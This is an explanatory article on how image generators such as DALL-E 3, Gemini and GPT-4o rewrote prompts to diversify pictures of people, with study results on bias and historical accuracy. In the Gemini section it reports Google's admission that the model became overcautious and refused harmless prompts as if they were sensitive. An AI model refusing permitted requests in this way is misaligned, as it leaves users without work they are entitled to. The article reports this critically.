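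*Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) describes a cleaner experiment on a later version of Stable Diffusion. The researchers requested images of people in various jobs, four at a time, and then had language models rewrite the same prompts. With the original prompts, eight sets of four contained no women and four contained no men. When Claude rewrote the prompts, every set included the under-represented gender. That gender was still missing from one set with ChatGPT, two with Mistral and seven with Llama. The more successful models described specific, visible features instead of just inserting the word "diverse". Rewriting prompts can therefore make images much more varied without retraining, but the results depend heavily on the wording, and OpenAI never published the wording it used.

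## Prompt rewriting in later image generators, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI disclosed prompt rewriting in DALL-E 3, the successor to DALL-E 2, from the start. The model's system card of 3 October 2023, a document about its risks and safeguards, described the practice. DALL-E 3 ran inside the chatbot ChatGPT, so users no longer prompted it directly. They told ChatGPT what they wanted, and its language model, GPT-4, wrote the prompt.

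### ChatGPT as the rewriter

Diversity was only one reason for the rewriting. OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to add details to vague requests so that the pictures would be more interesting. ChatGPT also removed the names of public figures, so "Lebron James as a jockey" became "a professional basketball player as a jockey".

A request for a picture of a person went through these steps:

1. The user typed a prompt such as "A portrait of a veterinarian".
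2. ChatGPT consulted standing instructions from OpenAI, known as a system prompt, on how to rewrite requests.
3. If the user's prompt left open who the person was, ChatGPT wrote a fuller description that could settle traits such as gender and ethnicity along with the setting.
4. DALL-E 3 drew the picture from ChatGPT's description.

The July 2022 system seems to have added a word or two to the end of a prompt. ChatGPT instead wrote whole sentences and could put "Black" next to the person it described. Sign tests should therefore have stopped working, because they relied on the added word appearing where the sign's text belonged.

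In an early trial, most of the people in DALL-E 3's pictures were white, young and female. The surplus of women is surprising because DALL-E 2 had produced a surplus of men, but early users chose which pictures to make, so the skew may partly reflect what they asked for. OpenAI responded by tuning ChatGPT's instructions so that it described a wider range of people. It also tried adding a second language model to rewrite ChatGPT's prompt again, and scored six combinations.

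| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a specially trained GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 (the version OpenAI launched) | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The scores combine several tests of whether the system changed the right prompts and what mix of races and genders it used. They appear to measure the rewritten text, not the people shown in the resulting pictures. OpenAI also warned that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so a score of 64.0 does not mean that 64% of prompts were handled correctly.

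Tuning the instructions raised the score by 3.2 points, while the best combination raised it by 16.3. OpenAI knew at launch that it had a more effective version, but it used the tuned instructions alone because a second rewrite would have made the system slower and more complex.

OpenAI also acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning, introduce its own biases, or go against what the user wanted. Early versions sometimes added people the user hadn't requested. In one example, the rewrite added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene of tiny potato kings in a potato palace.

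Smaller changes to a prompt could also affect other parts of the picture. When OpenAI added "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading in a park, the blurred background changed along with the man. In a concert scene with a woman playing the violin beside "an Asian man" with a guitar, the violinist also tended to look Asian. Using "African" instead did not affect her appearance. A rewriter can therefore add a word to the description of one person and change how another person looks.

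### Reading the rewritten prompts

People outside OpenAI could now read many of the rewritten prompts, which they could not do in 2022. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) quoted several from tests they ran that March and April. The prompt "A group of rich people" became a long description beginning "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people". Slightly fewer than half of the 20 resulting pictures showed some variety of skin tone, and few people in them looked Asian.

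The phrase "a group of" seemed to matter a great deal. When Baum and Villasenor asked for "rich people" without it, the rewritten prompt didn't mention diversity and the pictures showed little of it. They also made 20 pictures of "a successful person", and every one showed someone who appeared to be a young white man. The rewriter had added details like a tailored suit and an office tower, but none of the 20 rewritten prompts gave an ethnicity, gender or age, so those came from the image model.

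Seeing the text makes it possible to tell these two sources of bias apart, which users of DALL-E 2 could not do.

In *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, Ferreira (2025) tested longer requests by having ChatGPT write 80 short scenes about pastors, judges, rappers and poets, without demographic details, and then turn each scene into a picture. All 40 pastors and judges were white men. Women and non-white people appeared much more often as onlookers than as main characters.

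Ferreira suggested that the long prompts had circumvented OpenAI's diversity measures. That is possible, but Ferreira did not test short prompts on the same system, and Baum and Villasenor's three-word prompt had produced equally uniform results. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT rarely added demographic details when a picture centred on one person. The study was also small, and Ferreira alone classified the people in the pictures.

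Ferreira printed a prompt that ChatGPT had passed to DALL-E 3, so in 2024 users could get at least some of this text from the chatbot. But Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, wrote that the rewritten prompts seemed to be available only through OpenAI's API, which most ChatGPT users never use.

### How "traditional" entered the pictures

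Alsudais used the API's texts to study a different stereotype, people shown in traditional clothing. He asked DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro for people from 206 countries cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop, which produced 1,030 pictures from each model. People wore traditional clothing in 31% of DALL-E 3's pictures and 26% of Gemini's. Across both models, the share for the Middle East and North Africa was 70%. Some of these people were jogging or playing soccer in clothes unsuited to sport.

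The rewriting was part of the reason the pictures showed traditional clothing. When Alsudais asked for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home, the rewritten prompt added "traditional Saudi Arabian attire" and "a traditional Saudi dish". The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts behind pictures with traditional clothing, compared with 16.6% of the others.

Those percentages imply that about 279 of DALL-E 3's 1,030 rewritten prompts contained "traditional". Around 161 of these (58%) led to pictures with traditional clothing, compared with 159 of the other 751 (21%). The word might therefore explain some of the traditional clothing, but about half of the pictures showing it came from prompts without the word.

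Even the gap between 58% and 21% may overstate the effect of "traditional". ChatGPT's counterpart in the API added the word to 88% of the cooking prompts and 1% of the laptop prompts, and the image model may draw people in different clothes in a kitchen even without it. The word could also describe the food. A better test would be to delete "traditional" from the rewritten prompts and generate the same scenes again.

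The most common new word in the rewritten prompts was "diverse". The rewriting thus added both variety within groups and national stereotypes, but counting races and genders would have revealed only the variety.

### Gemini in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google let its Gemini chatbot make pictures of people, using the Imagen 2 image model. Users soon got racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, the opposite of the problem with the prompt "a successful person". Gizmodo (2024) described Black Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to make pictures of white people. On 22 February, Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Google had paused the feature after critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke".

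The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users came from all over the world. Someone who asked for football players, he said, would probably not want them all to be of one ethnicity, but someone who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

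Raghavan said two things had gone wrong. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which explains the soldiers. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts as if they were sensitive. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group.

The first failure shows a weakness in the condition OpenAI had announced in July 2022, which covered prompts that did not specify race or gender. "A German soldier in 1943" would meet that condition because it contains no word for race, even though the date and the army make some races much more likely than others. A system that only looks for missing words will treat this prompt just like "a firefighter".

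Raghavan did not explain what the tuning involved. Google could have rewritten prompts, trained the model differently or done both. Its post included neither the instructions nor a count of how often the errors occurred. Google's account doesn't establish that prompt rewriting caused the errors, although the episode is often treated as a failure of that method.

Meta made the same mistake as Google. Baum and Villasenor noted that critics had found diverse Founding Fathers in pictures from Meta's Imagine. They added that the right mix of people can depend on place as well as period, since a street scene in Reykjavik should not have the same mix as one in Tokyo.

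Google began restoring Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in August 2024, with a new model, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* promised early access for paying users, in English first, and mentioned technical improvements, better test sets and more attempts to provoke failures before release. It did not say how Gemini would decide when showing a range of people would be wrong.

### Measuring the cost in historical accuracy

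*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how requests for diversity affected pictures of historical groups. It tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion but could not include Gemini because of the pause.

The test set contains 756 groups of participants in real events, 600 for race and 156 for gender. A language model proposed the events and groups, then used Wikipedia passages to label which races or genders had taken part. Two people checked 130 of the entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

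For each group, the researchers asked for a picture of representative faces, first with a plain prompt and then with a request for diversity, such as "from diverse racial groups". Software sorted the faces into seven racial categories. One of the measures was the share of categories that the picture got right, whether by including a group that took part or by leaving out one that did not:

(groups correctly shown + groups correctly absent) / 7

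Suppose only white people took part in an event, and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian faces. The picture correctly includes white people and correctly leaves out four other groups, so it scores 5/7, or 71%, even though it wrongly adds two groups.

On race, DALL-E 3's accuracy fell from 65% with the plain prompt to between 56% and 57% with either of two diversity requests. Its pictures contained an average of 1.3 racial groups too many with the plain prompt and 2.0 to 2.2 too many with the requests. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less, from about 64% to between 59% and 61%.

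Wan and colleagues found that this surplus rose by an average of 182% for DALL-E 3. In the race results alone, it rose by about 57%. The race figures are safer to use because the gender surplus started very low, which pushes up the average, and one row of the gender results is identical for both image models, which may be a copying error.

The plain prompts may not have been a reliable baseline either. The researchers used DALL-E 3 through the API, where Alsudais later found that OpenAI was rewriting prompts, so OpenAI may have added some diversity before the researchers asked for it. Stable Diffusion, which the researchers ran themselves, had a similar score on plain prompts, which suggests that any rewriting made little difference to accuracy. Both scores were low even without a diversity request, and errors by the face-sorting software could explain part of this.

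This experiment also differs from what happened to Gemini's users because the diversity request was part of the prompt, so a model that followed it was doing what it was asked. The drop in accuracy shows that a blanket diversity instruction can make images of historical subjects less accurate, whoever wrote the instruction. It doesn't measure how often a commercial system would add one.

The proposed remedy was to have a language model gather facts from Wikipedia about who had taken part in the event and add them to the prompt. With the diversity request still in place, this raised DALL-E 3's accuracy on race to about 69%, higher than with the plain prompt. Telling the language model to think step by step worked less well. In one case, its reasoning correctly identified that only men had been involved, but its plan for the image still included women.

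### OpenAI's image models since March 2025

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with an image generator built into its GPT-4o model. DALL-E 3 had been a separate model that needed a written prompt from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contains the most detailed bias figures the company had published for an image generator. OpenAI produced them by running prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person" 20 times each.

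| Prompts about one person | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people | 7% | 4% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |

OpenAI concluded that the new generator was less biased on every metric, though it still favoured men and white people. Bias did fall on the summary measures OpenAI chose, but the combined share of the three Asian groups fell too. In July 2022 the company had aimed to reflect the world's population, but it now wrote that no single balance was correct and that it eventually wanted results suited to each user's location.

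The results in the DALL-E 3 column are poor for a system whose diversity rewriting was openly described. They fit what Baum and Villasenor saw, and suggest that the rewriting did little to diversify pictures of one person. In pictures of groups, DALL-E 3 did better on gender, with 61% men, but 81% of the people were still white.

OpenAI also reported Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a set is divided:

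−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is each gender's share. The result is 0 if everyone has the same gender and 1 if the split is even. A split of 79% to 21% gives 0.74, but OpenAI reported 0.27 for GPT-4o, probably because it calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. An entropy of 0.27 corresponds to a split of about 95% to 5%, so a typical prompt was much more one-sided than the overall total. More than half of the prompts produced the same gender all 20 times. A system could reach an even total by drawing every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman, but its average entropy across those prompts would be 0.

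The addendum also reports a test for the kind of error Gemini made. OpenAI used prompts such as "The founding fathers", for which it expected no variation, and measured how often the people in the images matched its expectations. GPT-4o scored 97% and DALL-E 3 scored 92%. If a user explicitly asked for different people, OpenAI expected the model to comply, even if the image would be historically inaccurate.

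OpenAI planned to address the remaining bias by adding more diverse examples to the last stage of training. It did not mention rewriting prompts as a remedy. This plan is closer to the retraining that Woolf wanted in 2022.

The later documents contain little information on whether the plan worked. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, dated 21 April, has no section on demographic representation. It describes a "thinking" mode that can search the web, develop a basic prompt into a finished picture, and turn requests for forbidden content into safe ones. Web search could supply historical facts like those that Wan and colleagues' language model took from Wikipedia, but OpenAI published no test of this.

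OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), dated 8 September, also does not address the subject. Its safety tests cover hateful, sexual and violent pictures, among others, but none measures who appears when a user types "a doctor". OpenAI may run such tests privately. But it has published less about representation in its 2026 models than it did about GPT-4o, and users cannot tell from these cards whether the system changes prompts to vary the people in the pictures.

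### Letting users choose the mix

Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built in *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation*. It adds words to prompts much as OpenAI did in July 2022, but lets the user see the words and set the weights.

In one example, a user asks for ten pictures of a kind doctor and gets mostly old white men. The user types "Ethnicity", and a language model suggests a list of labels, which the user can edit. The tool sorts the ten pictures by label and displays the counts as a bar chart. The user then drags the bars to the proportions they want, or presses a button to make the bars equal. For each new picture, the tool draws a label at random according to those proportions and adds it to the prompt.

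Random draws do not guarantee the chosen mix in a small set. With six equally likely labels and ten pictures, any one label has about a 16% chance, or (5/6)¹⁰, of never being drawn. OpenAI's 2022 system would have had the same problem with its sets of four if it drew words independently for each picture. Here, though, the new bar chart shows users which labels are missing, and they can try again.

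Michelessa and colleagues tested the tool with 20 people and found it more effective than ordinary prompting or automatic diversification by GPT-4o. It also suits users who want a consistent character across many images, such as storyboard artists, because nothing varies unless the user asks. However, users who request pictures of doctors and don't think to check their ethnicity will still get old white men.
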